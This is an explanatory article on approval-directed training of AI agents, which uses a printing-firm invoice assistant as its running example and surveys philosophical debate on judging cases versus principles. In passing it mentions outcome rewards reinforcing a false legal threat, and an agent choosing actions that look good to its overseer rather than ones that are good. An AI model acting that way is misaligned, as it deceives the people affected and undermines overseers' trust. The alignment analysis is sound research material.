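# Approval-directed training: teaching AI by judging its actions instead of writing down principles

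## What it means to train an agent by approving its actions

Approval-directed training is a method for teaching an artificial intelligence (AI) system how to behave. A person rates a specific action that the system might take in a specific situation, without having to write down in advance what makes an action good or waiting to see how the action turns out. Training then adjusts the system towards the actions that this person would rate highest. The idea comes from research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want. It is an alternative to the more familiar approaches of rewarding a system for its results and giving it general principles to follow.

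### Agents, rewards and overseers

In AI, an agent is any system that observes its situation and chooses actions. Engineers often train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent towards the actions that earn more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F by turning a heater on or off. It earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. After many rounds it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, because that pattern has earned more reward.

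Rewards usually arrive over a series of steps, and ordinary reinforcement learning aims at their total. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, training maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later adds 0.81 to the credit for the present action. With γ at 0, it adds nothing, and the credit for each action depends only on its immediate reward. Researchers call this myopic training, and approval-directed training relies on it.

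The thermostat's reward comes from a one-line formula. Most work people want to delegate has no such formula, so someone has to judge the agent's actions. This judge is called the overseer and can be a person, a person with assistants, or a model that stands in for a person. The overseer's rating of one action in one situation is called the approval of that action.

### Outcomes, principles and actions

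Suppose the owner of a small printing firm has an AI assistant that handles unpaid invoices. A bookshop owes her $1,200 and is three weeks late. Last week its manager wrote that a burst pipe had flooded the stockroom. The assistant can email a firm demand, email a friendly reminder, offer instalments, or wait.

The owner can teach the assistant by judging outcomes. A month after the assistant acts, the accounting software records a 1 if the money came in and a 0 if it didn't. The owner doesn't need an opinion about the emails. Training then reinforces whatever the assistant did before the payment, including a false threat of legal action if that brought the money in.

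She can also state a principle, such as "send a polite reminder to any customer more than fourteen days late". It covers thousands of invoices that she will never see, but a person or system must still decide how to apply it to cases it doesn't mention, such as a customer whose bookshop has flooded.

She can instead judge the action. She reads the draft email together with the invoice and the manager's message, and gives the draft a score. Scoring it involves forecasting its consequences, which may include whether the email will bring the money in and how it will affect an old customer's goodwill. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) formally defines δ(s, a) as the human's approval of action a in situation s. If the human prefers one action to another in that situation, the preferred action has the higher δ, and the best policy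 takes the action with the highest expected δ in every situation. Because the human already considers an action's long-term consequences when judging it, training can set γ to 0 and still produce an agent whose behaviour serves long-term ends. The scores only have to put the actions in the right order, so they need not estimate the dollars recovered.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, adds the restriction that the rating must not depend on watching what the action led to. An owner who waits for the bank statement before scoring the email is giving an outcome reward. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, an overseer who plays out the whole sequence of events and adds up the rewards is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. The overseer can still put as much effort as she likes into the rating, for example by commissioning a research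 project or consulting a prediction market.

The owner rates individual emails, and the trained system has to generalise from those ratings to decide what to do about the next customer. A principle, by contrast, already covers new cases in its wording. This difference matters a good deal when asking whether people judge particular cases or general principles more reliably, a question on which philosophers have long disagreed.

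The line between an action and its outcome is also less sharp than it looks in the bookshop example. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who proposed the method, illustrated this with chess in an essay on the website Arbital. A player can judge a move (castling looks best), its consequences (the bishop should survive), the result of the game, or what winning would do for the player's life. A player can also judge single steps in the thinking that produced the move. Christiano acknowledged that it was not clear where along this scale the important difference lies. The owner of the printing firm could likewise judge anything from the wording of an email to the solvency of her business, and whoever sets up the training has to choose a point on that scale.

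### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano stated the rule in a 2014 essay that survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. In it, Arthur is the agent and Hugh is the overseer. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

The word "expected" matters because Arthur is seldom certain what Hugh would say. Suppose the invoice assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that the owner would rate the instalment offer 0.9 and a 30% chance that she would find it too soft and rate it 0.4. The expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75. If the assistant is sure that a friendly reminder would get 0.7, it offers instalments because their expected rating is higher.

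Hugh doesn't actually rate most actions. Christiano described how a program might obtain his hypothetical ratings from a system that answers questions in ordinary language. For each available action, the program asks how good Hugh would judge it to be, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It then picks the action with the highest rating. Because Hugh's deliberation is imaginary, he can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a second, and he can have computers and a staff of assistants. Christiano's list of resources also included the benefit of hindsight, but the later restriction by Farquhar and colleagues rules this out where hindsight means seeing what the action caused.

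The way Hugh sets his ratings can lead Arthur to act badly. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Christiano offered two fixes and thought Hugh should probably use both. Hugh can rate the choice by what Arthur knew, so that driving earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes, for example by giving 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, 1 for a safe crossing or a necessary detour, and 0.995 for a detour that turns out to be unnecessary. Driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has one of about 0.995, so Arthur takes the detour.

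Christiano was arguing against agents that pursue a goal. He returned to the comparison about a year later in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*. A goal-directed agent maximises U, a function that scores possible futures. An approval-directed agent maximises V(a), the extent to which its human operator would, on reflection, consider a to be a good action. He expected V to be easier to define than U, and mistakes in V to do less damage.

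Christiano separately contrasted approval with ethical principles, mostly in passing. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, he considered a trading system that follows a simple rule of buying any asset whose price it expects to be higher tomorrow. The rule does not account for the possibility that the asset might be frozen, or that the purchase might be unethical or politically awkward. He also saw an advantage in V because the designers need not commit themselves to one formulation of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results. If a theory has repugnant implications in some case, the operator can disapprove of acting on them in that case. The two contrasts need separate evidence, because showing that the owner judges emails better than she judges payment records would not show that she judges emails better than she writes rules.

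### A protocol that someone could build

The 2014 rule does not explain how Arthur comes to know what Hugh would say. Christiano later answered this in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* by having a human occasionally carry out the hypothetical review. Each time the system has to act, the learning program proposes an action. The system usually takes it, but with a small probability it instead sends a description of the action to a human operator, who scores it from −1 to 1. Training pushes the learning program towards the actions that would score highest if the operator reviewed them.

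If a learner proposes 10,000 emails and the review rate is 1%, the owner reads about 100 and the other 9,900 or so are sent unreviewed. At six minutes each, the reviews take her ten hours, whereas reading every email would take a thousand. Suppose that among the 100, emails making firm demands receive an average score of −0.4 and friendlier ones average +0.5. The learner shifts towards friendly emails in all its work, because it also writes the emails that nobody reads. Unreviewed emails have no score and do not enter the training data as scored examples, so the comparison remains +0.5 against −0.4 whether the owner reads 1% or 10% of the emails. A higher review rate gives the learner more examples to learn from.

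The emails have to be chosen at random for this to work. If the owner reviewed only emails that had provoked complaints, her sample would be unrepresentative, and outcomes would again influence the training through her selection. Labelling a small random sample of the system's real decisions also keeps its training cases similar to those it meets in use, a benefit Christiano discussed in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. A system can go wrong when the two differ.

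In addition to the learner that proposes actions (A), the full protocol has a second learner (B) that raises objections.

1. A proposes an action. With probability 99% the system takes it and moves on.
2. With probability 1% the proposal goes to B, which either lets it pass or challenges it. If B lets it pass, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges the proposal, the system calls in the human operator.
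4. The operator can start up further approval-directed agents as assistants, to look for faults in the proposal. These assistants work under a stricter setting, in which every action they propose goes to a B for possible challenge.
5. The operator gives A a score of +1 or −1 according to whether the proposal seems good, and gives B +1 or −1 according to whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system takes no action on the challenged proposal. It goes back to the start and asks A for a new one.

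If B puts the chance that the operator will endorse a challenge at p, challenging has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and staying quiet scores 0. B therefore does best to challenge when p is above one half. In the invoice example, B might challenge 15 of the 100 proposals that reach it. The other 85 emails go out, the owner examines the 15, and A drafts 15 replacements. The owner saves more time, but A now gets scores only on proposals that B challenged, rather than on a purely random sample.

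Christiano stressed that a programmer could literally write this code, but also that it would not perform well in most domains with the learning methods of the time. Getting enough judgements is also difficult. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, points out that a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, so an AI system doing years of work might need billions or trillions of evaluations, more than any firm could hire people to make. A learned substitute for the overseer therefore has to do most of the rating, and Byrnes leaves open what happens when the substitute and the overseer disagree. Byrnes rejects the algorithms Christiano later proposed for building such agents, but still thinks the idea of approval-direction is worth pursuing without them.

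### Imitation, RLHF and asking permission

Approval-directed training is closely related to several other approaches. Christiano grouped it with agents that do what the user would tell them to do, and called this family "act-based".

An imitator predicts what a person would do and does that. A perfect imitator never does anything the person would not, so imitation seems safer than approval, but it can go wrong when the agent cannot copy the person perfectly. Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, shows this with a robot that learns to stack blocks. The human teacher stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over exactly as the human does. If the robot is scored by how often it does the same thing as the human, always failing scores 5% and always stacking slowly scores 0%, because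 the human never stacks slowly, so the robot imitates best by failing every time. An overseer who rates actions would instead give the slow, successful stack a high score. Similarly, a business owner who chases her debts by telephone gives an assistant that can only write emails nothing useful to copy, but she can still judge whether its emails are good.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is much closer. Developers have used it widely to turn language models into chatbots, and Lambert describes the usual method. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect human preferences between answers to the same prompt and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences as a score. They then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for differing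 too much from the starting model. The reward model is a learned substitute for the human judge, of the kind that Byrnes thinks approval-directed agents need.

RLHF usually gives one score to a complete answer, even though a language model writes it in small pieces of text called tokens. The prompts typically come from a fixed collection, so the answer does not affect which prompt comes next. If the whole answer counts as a single action, and the human judges have not seen what came of it, a chatbot trained in this way very nearly fits the definition of approval-directed training. The methods differ when the agent takes several actions in a row. Suppose the invoice assistant exchanges five emails with the bookshop. A developer can extend RLHF by giving one score to the whole exchange, or by letting the scores of later emails count towards earlier ones. Either way, the first email gets credit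 for what it leads to. Under approval-directed training, each of the five emails gets its own rating, and the fifth rating does not affect the credit for the first.

Training an agent by approving its actions differs from making it ask permission, because training changes what the agent will do next time. An email assistant that asks permission sends its owner each draft and waits. She can stop a bad email, but the assistant doesn't necessarily learn from her refusal, and she has 10,000 requests to answer. Uesato and colleagues describe a way to combine the two, in which the agent sends a supervisor a description of its intended action and acts only after the supervisor has scored it. The agent learns from the scores, and the designers may also let it do nothing when a score is too low. Uesato and colleagues call this arrangement impractical but use it to explain their own method.

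Christiano wanted something between constant supervision and none, which he called a human in the counterfactual loop. The system does what it predicts a person would have told it to do, and consults the person on a tiny random fraction of decisions. He suggested 0.001%, or one in 100,000. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended a $50,000 grant for his work on this, titled *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. Such rare review does little to stop any particular mistake. Even if a person reviews a random 1% of emails, a disastrous draft has a 99% chance of going out unreviewed. For high-stakes decisions, Christiano suggested that Hugh should sometimes give his highest rating to stopping to consult the real Hugh, even when Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. An assistant trained on such ratings would ask its owner before threatening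 the bookshop with a lawyer.

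## Philosophical arguments for and against trusting judgements of cases over principles

Most philosophers who have compared verdicts on cases with general principles asked which is better evidence of what is right. Approval-directed training depends on a more modest premise. Scoring emails makes sense for the owner of the printing firm only if her verdicts guide the assistant better than any rule she could write.

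The premise is that the overseer will rate better actions above worse ones often enough, and make mild enough mistakes, for the agent to behave acceptably in the situations it will meet. The method is preferable to written principles only if the agent also behaves better than one trained on principles the same people could write. The overseer can meet this standard without special insight into moral truth, and she may use principles when rating actions. Even if judgements of cases are generally a better guide than principles, the premise can fail because she may be tired, badly informed or prejudiced against a customer.

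### Duties that conflict

*What Makes Right Acts Right?* (Ross, 1930) is a classic account of why principles do not settle particular cases. Ross thought it right to break a promise to meet a friend for a trivial purpose if that were the only way to prevent a serious accident. Some of his contemporaries explained such verdicts by saying that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Ross answered with a case in which keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good and breaking it to help B would produce 1,001. He doubted that anyone would think one extra unit justified breaking the promise. On his view, a promise has a weight of its own, which a much greater good can override.

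Ross used the term prima facie duty for a feature that would make an act a duty if nothing else of moral significance counted against it. His list, which he did not claim was complete, covered keeping promises, repairing past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring others. He thought the duty not to injure was generally more binding than the duty to help, but he gave no formula for resolving conflicts. The agent has to study the situation until one duty seems more pressing than the rest. Ross compared this to judging a poem, since nobody works out how beautiful a poem is by reasoning from a list of its merits and faults. The owner of the printing firm may likewise feel gratitude to an old customer and an obligation to be fair to the customers who paid on time. Ross's list helps her identify these duties, but she still has to judge which is more pressing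 in order to decide which email to send.

Ross thought principles were more certain than verdicts on cases. In his view, a mature person who thinks about the principles can see that they are true, much as one sees that an axiom of arithmetic is true. He considered a verdict on a particular act only a probable opinion, partly because any act will help or harm people in ways that nobody foresees. His view therefore supports the claim that someone has to judge the case, but gives much less support to the claim that people judge cases well. He did think that people who reflect on the features of an act are more likely to do their duty than people who don't, and added: "With this greater likelihood we must be content." Approval-directed training needs little more than for reflection to make good judgements more likely.

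The philosopher Stephen Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, recalled a television report about a disabled young woman whose social security payments did not cover her rent and food. She started a telephone answering service from her bedside, which earned less than a living wage but made up the difference. When the local office heard about it, officials cut her benefits and ordered her to repay some of what she had received. She later took her own life. The office was applying a reasonable principle, that benefits are for people who lack income and should fall when income rises. The principle failed badly in her case because her benefits had never been enough to live on, and the office was taking away money she needed for things benefits are meant to cover. An official who had her rent and food bills, and the discretion to act on them, could have seen this.

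The reporter said that there should be a rule to prevent such things. Someone could write one, such as a rule that ignores any earnings a claimant needs for rent and food. Philosophers call this specification: adding detail to a principle until it handles the cases its general wording got wrong. Beauchamp recommended it in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* as the way to make broad principles usable. But as Arras pointed out in *Principles and Particularity*, whoever writes the exception must weigh the same competing considerations as someone judging the case. The writer makes that judgement in advance and records it for later use.

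Razeghi (2026) makes a similar argument about AI in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, citing findings that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of the human preference data used in alignment. A developer who writes principles therefore still depends on case judgements, whether a person or a model makes them.

Ross believed that a promise always counts in favour of keeping it, even when something else outweighs it. Jonathan Dancy went further. He is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that a feature which counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. But if I then discover that you stole it from a library, Dancy argued in *Moral Reasons* (1993), I have no reason to give it back to you, not even a weak one. Similarly,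 pleasure in an activity usually counts in its favour, but pleasure in another person's pain makes an act worse. If Dancy is right, giving the invoice assistant a list of factors with fixed weights would mislead it. A history of late payment might justify a firm email to one customer and a relaxed one to another, who always pays in the end.

Critics doubt that anyone could judge cases in this way without general ideas. Beauchamp's example is a patient, M, who will die without bone marrow from S. No number of such facts implies that S ought to donate unless we add a premise about what people owe each other. Arras similarly argued that comparing a new case with an old one requires a standard for deciding which similarities matter.

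Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith raised a further difficulty in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn to use moral words from a limited number of examples, so the examples must contain a pattern. An agent in training needs such a pattern too. If the relevance of every feature shifted unpredictably, the assistant could learn nothing about the next email from a hundred scored ones. Approval-directed training therefore cannot rely on the most radical form of particularism. It is suited to cases where good actions follow patterns regular enough to learn from examples but too intricate for the owner to write down.

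### Agreement on cases without agreement on reasons

Albert Jonsen and Toulmin defended a more moderate method, casuistry, in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Casuists settle a difficult case by comparing it with cases whose answers are already clear. Arras illustrates this with research on people who have not consented. The clear case is the Nazi doctors' experiments exposing prisoners to lethal cold. In the difficult case, the medical director of a nursing home wants to find out why some patients with Alzheimer's disease, who cannot consent, refuse to eat. A casuist asks who the subjects are, what the researchers will do to them, where, and at what stage of their lives. Filming meals in a regulated nursing home, with the families' consent and an ethics committee's oversight, differs so much from the Nazi experiments that it may be acceptable.

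Casuists say that we are most certain about clear cases. People are surer that the Nazi experiments were wrong than they are of any theory that explains why, and they would reject a theory that approved of them. This argument is strong, but only for clear cases, and an overseer who reviews a random sample of an agent's actions will see many that are much less clear.

Toulmin's main evidence came from the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which the US Congress set up in the 1970s to make recommendations on the ethics of medical and psychological research. Toulmin worked with its eleven commissioners, five of them scientists and the rest lawyers, theologians and other non-scientists. He reported that they came close to agreement on almost everything, including detailed recommendations, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with easier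 ones. This was despite onlookers' expectations of endless dispute. The commissioners disagreed when they explained the principles behind their recommendations, with Catholics appealing to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones. Toulmin concluded that they were surer of their shared verdicts, such as the kind of consent needed for research on five-year-olds, than of the principles supposed to support them.

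Jonsen was one of the commissioners, and his account is less favourable to casuistry than Toulmin's. In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, a talk to a later national commission, he recalled that the commissioners believed in principles even though they worked through cases. Their Belmont Report named three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Jonsen thought it clearly put respect for persons first, and so consent. The commissioners therefore had more common ground than Toulmin's story suggests. It is harder to tell how much the three principles contributed to the verdicts. Beauchamp, whose job was to write them up, recalled in an interview published by the US health department that he had asked the Commission's staff director what the principles meant. The director wasn't sure, doubted that the commissioners were sure either, and told Beauchamp to find out.

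The Commission is one group, and its members reached agreement by talking to each other, whereas an owner scoring emails works alone. Other groups have been able to say which principles were at stake but not agree on what to do. *The Value of Consensus* (Benjamin, 1995) describes a hospital ethics committee that was drawing up a policy on blood transfusions for Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids them. Its members could not agree whether a pregnant patient had the same right as other adult Witnesses to refuse a life-saving transfusion. After two years they gave up, described the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and her clinician. Benjamin also notes that philosophers have long denied that agreement by itself makes a position right.

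The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that leaving deeper reasons unsettled is often sensible. In an incompletely theorized agreement, people accept a particular result, or a narrow rule, without accepting the same theory of why it is right. They may agree to protect an endangered species even though some think people owe something to nature, others want a stable ecosystem, and others think the species might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought such agreements suited judges, who must decide many cases in little time and respect colleagues with other views. People can also agree on a principle, such as equality, while disagreeing about what it requires.

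Raters with different moral outlooks could benefit in the same way. A Catholic and a humanist might give an email the same score without negotiating a shared list of principles. But their agreement may not extend to new cases. Suppose both approve of offering the flooded bookshop instalments, one out of compassion and the other because the shop is a valuable customer. They may disagree about a flooded customer who is closing down and will never place another order. Their scores for the bookshop email do not determine what the assistant should do about that customer.

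### Letting principles and cases correct each other

John Rawls proposed a way of using case judgements to find principles in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). His method relies on competent judges, who are reasonably intelligent, know the ordinary facts of the world, listen to reasons and can sympathise with other people's interests. Their judgements count only if they do not stand to gain or lose from the decision, have looked carefully into the facts of a real conflict and feel certain of the answer. Other competent judges must also tend to agree, and the judgement must not come from consciously applying a principle, since the aim is to discover principles from the judgements.

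The next step is to look for principles that would lead anyone who applied them carefully to the same verdicts, case by case. Rawls left the verdicts open to revision. When a principle conflicts with some of them, the judges reconsider both. If the principle still seems reasonable and the verdicts now seem mistaken, that counts in favour of the principle.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the goal of this kind of mutual correction reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the moral convictions they are most confident in, looks for principles that fit them, and revises either side until they agree. The starting convictions can be general. Beauchamp's examples include rejecting racial discrimination and religious intolerance. He came to treat reflective equilibrium as the proper method for an ethics of principles, and Arras thought moderate casuists could accept it too. The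 dispute between principlists and moderate casuists over whether cases or principles come first had largely become one about emphasis.

Rawls's restrictions also show how far ordinary approval can fall short of considered judgement. The owner of the printing firm judges real cases, as Rawls wanted, but she stands to gain from every payment. She also has to score whichever emails come up for review, even when she feels unsure. Scores given in a hurry would fail Rawls's test altogether. Christiano's imaginary Hugh, who has hours to think and a staff to help him, comes closer to passing.

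A more basic difference is that Rawls wanted written principles, which his judges could read, compare with their verdicts and use to change their minds, while training produces an agent that has picked up a pattern from the scores. If the pattern includes a mistake, the owner has no written statement of it to reject. She would have to look for the mistake in the agent's behaviour, or examine the principles behind her scores before giving them.

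### Verdicts moved by irrelevant features

Peter Singer and Joshua Greene doubt that intuitive verdicts deserve even this provisional trust. They offer debunking arguments, which explain a belief by a cause that has nothing to do with whether it is true. Their main example is a pair of cases about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to pull a switch that diverts the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge into its path, although that would also kill one and save five. Greene and colleagues found that people were considerably more willing to use a switch to drop the man through a trapdoor than to push him by hand. Greene argued that the use of muscular force makes no moral difference, so a verdict that depends on it is unreliable.

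In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer added an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could only kill each other at close range, so humans evolved a strong emotional reaction to that kind of violence but none to pulling a switch. Singer concluded that moral theories need not fit such reactions, and he objected to reflective equilibrium because it gives them weight as data. He preferred to start from principles that survive critical reflection.

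Peter Unger's paired rescue cases are closer to everyday life. In *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), a driver with a restored vintage car meets a stranger with a badly injured leg. Taking him to hospital would save the leg but do thousands of dollars of damage to the leather seats, so the driver leaves him there. In the other case, someone throws away a charity's letter asking for $100, and as a result more than thirty additional children die. Most people condemn the driver severely and hardly blame the person who ignored the letter, although responding to the letter would have taken much less money and saved lives rather than a leg. Unger looked for a difference that would justify the two verdicts and found none he thought good enough. He attributed much of the contrast to how conspicuous the stranger's need is. He concluded that people should change their verdict on the letter, because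 their own basic values already require them to help.

Selim Berker identified a weak point in these arguments in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). Science can show that muscular force affects our verdicts, but deciding whether it ought to requires a moral judgement, which could itself be mistaken. A defender of case judgements can therefore reply either that Unger's examples show only that one verdict in each pair is wrong, or that he overlooked a difference that matters. This seems a fair reply to anyone who wants to discard all intuitions about cases, but it does not help someone who reaches different verdicts on two cases and can find no difference between them that she is prepared to defend as relevant.

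The owner of the printing firm could find herself in that position. Suppose two customers each owe $1,200, are three weeks late and have had a flood. One explains this in a charming, fluent letter, while the other writes in clumsy English and sounds abrupt. The assistant drafts the same firm demand to both. The owner reads the drafts a week apart. She scores the first −0.5 because it is harsh on someone in trouble, and the second +0.6 because the customer seems evasive. She feels confident both times, and later sees the two files side by side.

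The principle that she should treat like cases alike shows that the scores are inconsistent, but not which one to change. To decide that, she needs a more specific principle, such as that a customer's command of English is no reason to treat them more harshly. Once she accepts it, she should lower the second score, however confident she was when she gave it. Had she never compared the files, training would have taught the assistant to send harsher emails to people who write poor English.

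The example shows that a debunking argument can apply to approval-directed training without involving trolleys. Its force depends on whether irrelevant features influence the overseer in the cases this agent handles. Rating actions one at a time makes such influence hard to notice, and a vivid detail in one file may have the same effect as the stranger's injured leg. The owner can reduce the risk by comparing similar cases before she scores them, or by hiding details that should not matter. Both remedies use a principle to improve her approval without requiring her to replace it with a rulebook.

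### Decisions that strangers have to accept

Toulmin's history of Roman law explains why people who trust case judgement may still want rules. He wrote that for roughly the first three hundred years, Roman priests called pontiffs settled disputes case by case and did not have to give reasons. This worked because early Rome was a small community whose citizens shared ideas of fairness and trusted the pontiffs. As the city grew, junior judges who lacked that trust had to take some of the cases, and rules kept their decisions consistent. Rules also gave law schools something to teach and officials something to administer, and they helped the Romans reconcile their own law with the customs of the peoples they conquered. The printing firm resembles early Rome, but an AI system that serves strangers in many countries is more like the empire. Toulmin wanted discretion to balance rules, not to replace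 them.

Published rules also let people plan. A customer who knows that the firm sends no demands for fourteen days can arrange her payments and complain if a demand arrives on day ten. She cannot plan around scores that the owner has not yet given. Case reasoning is also easier to misuse. Beauchamp attributes the decline of classical casuistry after 1650 to its laxity, since skilled casuists could justify opposite conclusions about the same case. Jonsen, though a casuist himself, warned that unscrupulous people are eager to find exceptions that benefit them.

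Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind makes the fullest case for principles in AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He starts from what Rawls called reasonable pluralism, the idea that thoughtful people hold different moral views and that evidence and argument will not bring them all to agree. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on them. Gabriel therefore thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse from within their different outlooks.

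Gabriel considers three ways of choosing principles for AI. The first is to look for principles that people already share, even if for different reasons, and he regards human rights as the most promising candidate. The second uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests they would want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off. The third is to combine people's views through voting and public discussion.

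Gabriel also discusses systems that learn from examples of good conduct, so that nobody has to state principles in advance. He considers these worthwhile technical projects but denies that they avoid the moral question, because someone must still decide whose conduct the system should learn from and whether to leave out people whose behaviour is plainly unethical. What people do or believe cannot settle how they ought to act, because they may be wrong. The same objection applies to approval-directed training, whose designers must choose an overseer and cannot justify that choice with the overseer's own ratings.

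Gabriel acknowledges that written principles have a corresponding difficulty. He cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but differed substantially on what these words meant and how to put them into practice. People who sign the same statement about fairness may still disagree about who should get a loan. Gabriel therefore wants a process that produces detailed guidance and includes people whom the existing codes have left out. He also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, since past societies accepted serious injustices. This warning applies equally to an overseer's verdicts and to a list of principles.

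In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) argues that an AI system's operation must be justifiable to the people it affects, and that the principles should be sensitive to context. This demands more than the premise approval-directed training needs, which is that overseers judge actions reliably, because a very reliable overseer could still have no right to decide for everyone else. That hardly matters in the printing firm, since the owner is entitled to choose how her business writes to its customers, within the law, but it matters a great deal if the agent decides welfare claims. A government could choose its overseers fairly, perhaps by lot, as juries are chosen. But a claimant whom the agent turns down would still be owed an explanation, and a rating of 0.4 does not give her a reason she could accept or dispute.

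## The argument for rating actions instead of outcomes

Christiano expected approval to be easier to define than a goal, and mistakes in defining it to be less dangerous. He gave several reasons in essays from 2014 onwards, some stronger than others.

### Two boxes and a bridge

In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano pointed out that the futures a goal-directed agent has to compare may span billions of years and contain worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers. To score such a future, people would have to learn things humanity doesn't yet know and decide what kind of society they want. But an overseer only has to know what the agent knows to rate its actions well enough to guide it.

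In his example, one of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Suppose Arthur's evidence makes A 70% likely. If Hugh considers the same evidence for as long as Arthur does, he rates A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, and Arthur opens A. A much wiser Hugh might work out where the diamond is and rate that box 1 and the other 0. But Arthur can't work it out, so he still expects A's rating to be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and he opens A regardless of Hugh's extra wisdom.

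Christiano considered the scheme practical because people could actually do this amount of thinking, with help from AI systems, and use the resulting ratings as training examples. That made it "something we could literally build today". But the overseer would know only what a person can learn in, say, a week of working with existing systems, and he called it a big open question whether that would be enough.

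The argument is sound about facts but less persuasive about values, because everyone in the example wants the diamond. The owner of the printing firm may know exactly what her assistant knows about the bookshop and still be unsure how much an old customer's goodwill is worth to her. She needs a rough answer before she can rate today's email, but it doesn't have to hold for a billion years, and if she gets it wrong she can rate next month's emails differently.

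Rating actions causes problems when Hugh and Arthur know different things. In the bridge example, all-or-nothing ratings led Arthur to cross despite a 1% chance of collapse. He took the detour only when the ratings reflected the stakes.

The detour's rating also determines how much risk Arthur will take. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to a safe crossing, 0 to a collapse and 0.999 to any detour. If the chance of collapse is p, driving across has an expected rating of 1 − p, so Arthur does it only when p is below one in a thousand. If Hugh had given the detour 0.98, which may seem like a small penalty for lost time, Arthur would accept the 1% risk and drive across.

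So when Arthur is unsure what Hugh knows, the ratings have to put the actions in the right order, and the gaps between them have to reflect how bad a collapse is compared with a longer journey. Christiano's other fix, rating only on Arthur's evidence, avoids this problem. Arthur can then predict the ratings, and any numbers that put the detour above driving will do. As Christiano noted in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, rating this way is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking. It becomes difficult once Arthur is the better thinker.

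### When the agent knows more than its overseer

Suppose Arthur has learned from thousands of boxes that a faint scratch, like the one on box B, makes a diamond 90% likely. Hugh would dismiss the scratch and rate A higher, so Arthur, predicting this, opens A. Arthur chooses actions that look good to Hugh, unlike an ideal chess program, which chooses moves that are good. Christiano accepted that, in general, an approval-directed agent's decisions can be no better than the weaker of the agent and its overseer allows.

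Christiano replied that Hugh can take far longer over each decision than Arthur does, and can also judge smaller decisions. In chess, for example, Hugh can rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to examine next, rather than his moves. If Arthur makes billions of such choices, and Hugh would endorse each one after careful thought, the resulting player can be much better than Hugh.

A more ambitious reply is to let the agent help its own overseer. In Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, Christiano suggested that a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one that is smarter still. Hugh, the overseer, may consult Arthur, the agent, before he rates an action. Arthur's advice is also an action, so Hugh oversees that too, again with Arthur's help. The advice is of little use at first, but it improves as ratings accumulate,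 so Hugh's later ratings are better informed.

Researchers call the general technique amplification. Christiano and Amodei, writing for OpenAI, presented it as a way to train AI on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge directly, and said they had done only preliminary work on it. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human who answers questions with the help of a model M. Imitative amplification trains M to give the answers that Amp(M) would give, while approval-based amplification trains it to give the answers that Amp(M) would rate highest. In the printing firm, the owner would score drafts with help from the current assistant, which would look up payment histories and point out ambiguous wording. Training on those scores would produce a better assistant to help her with the next round.

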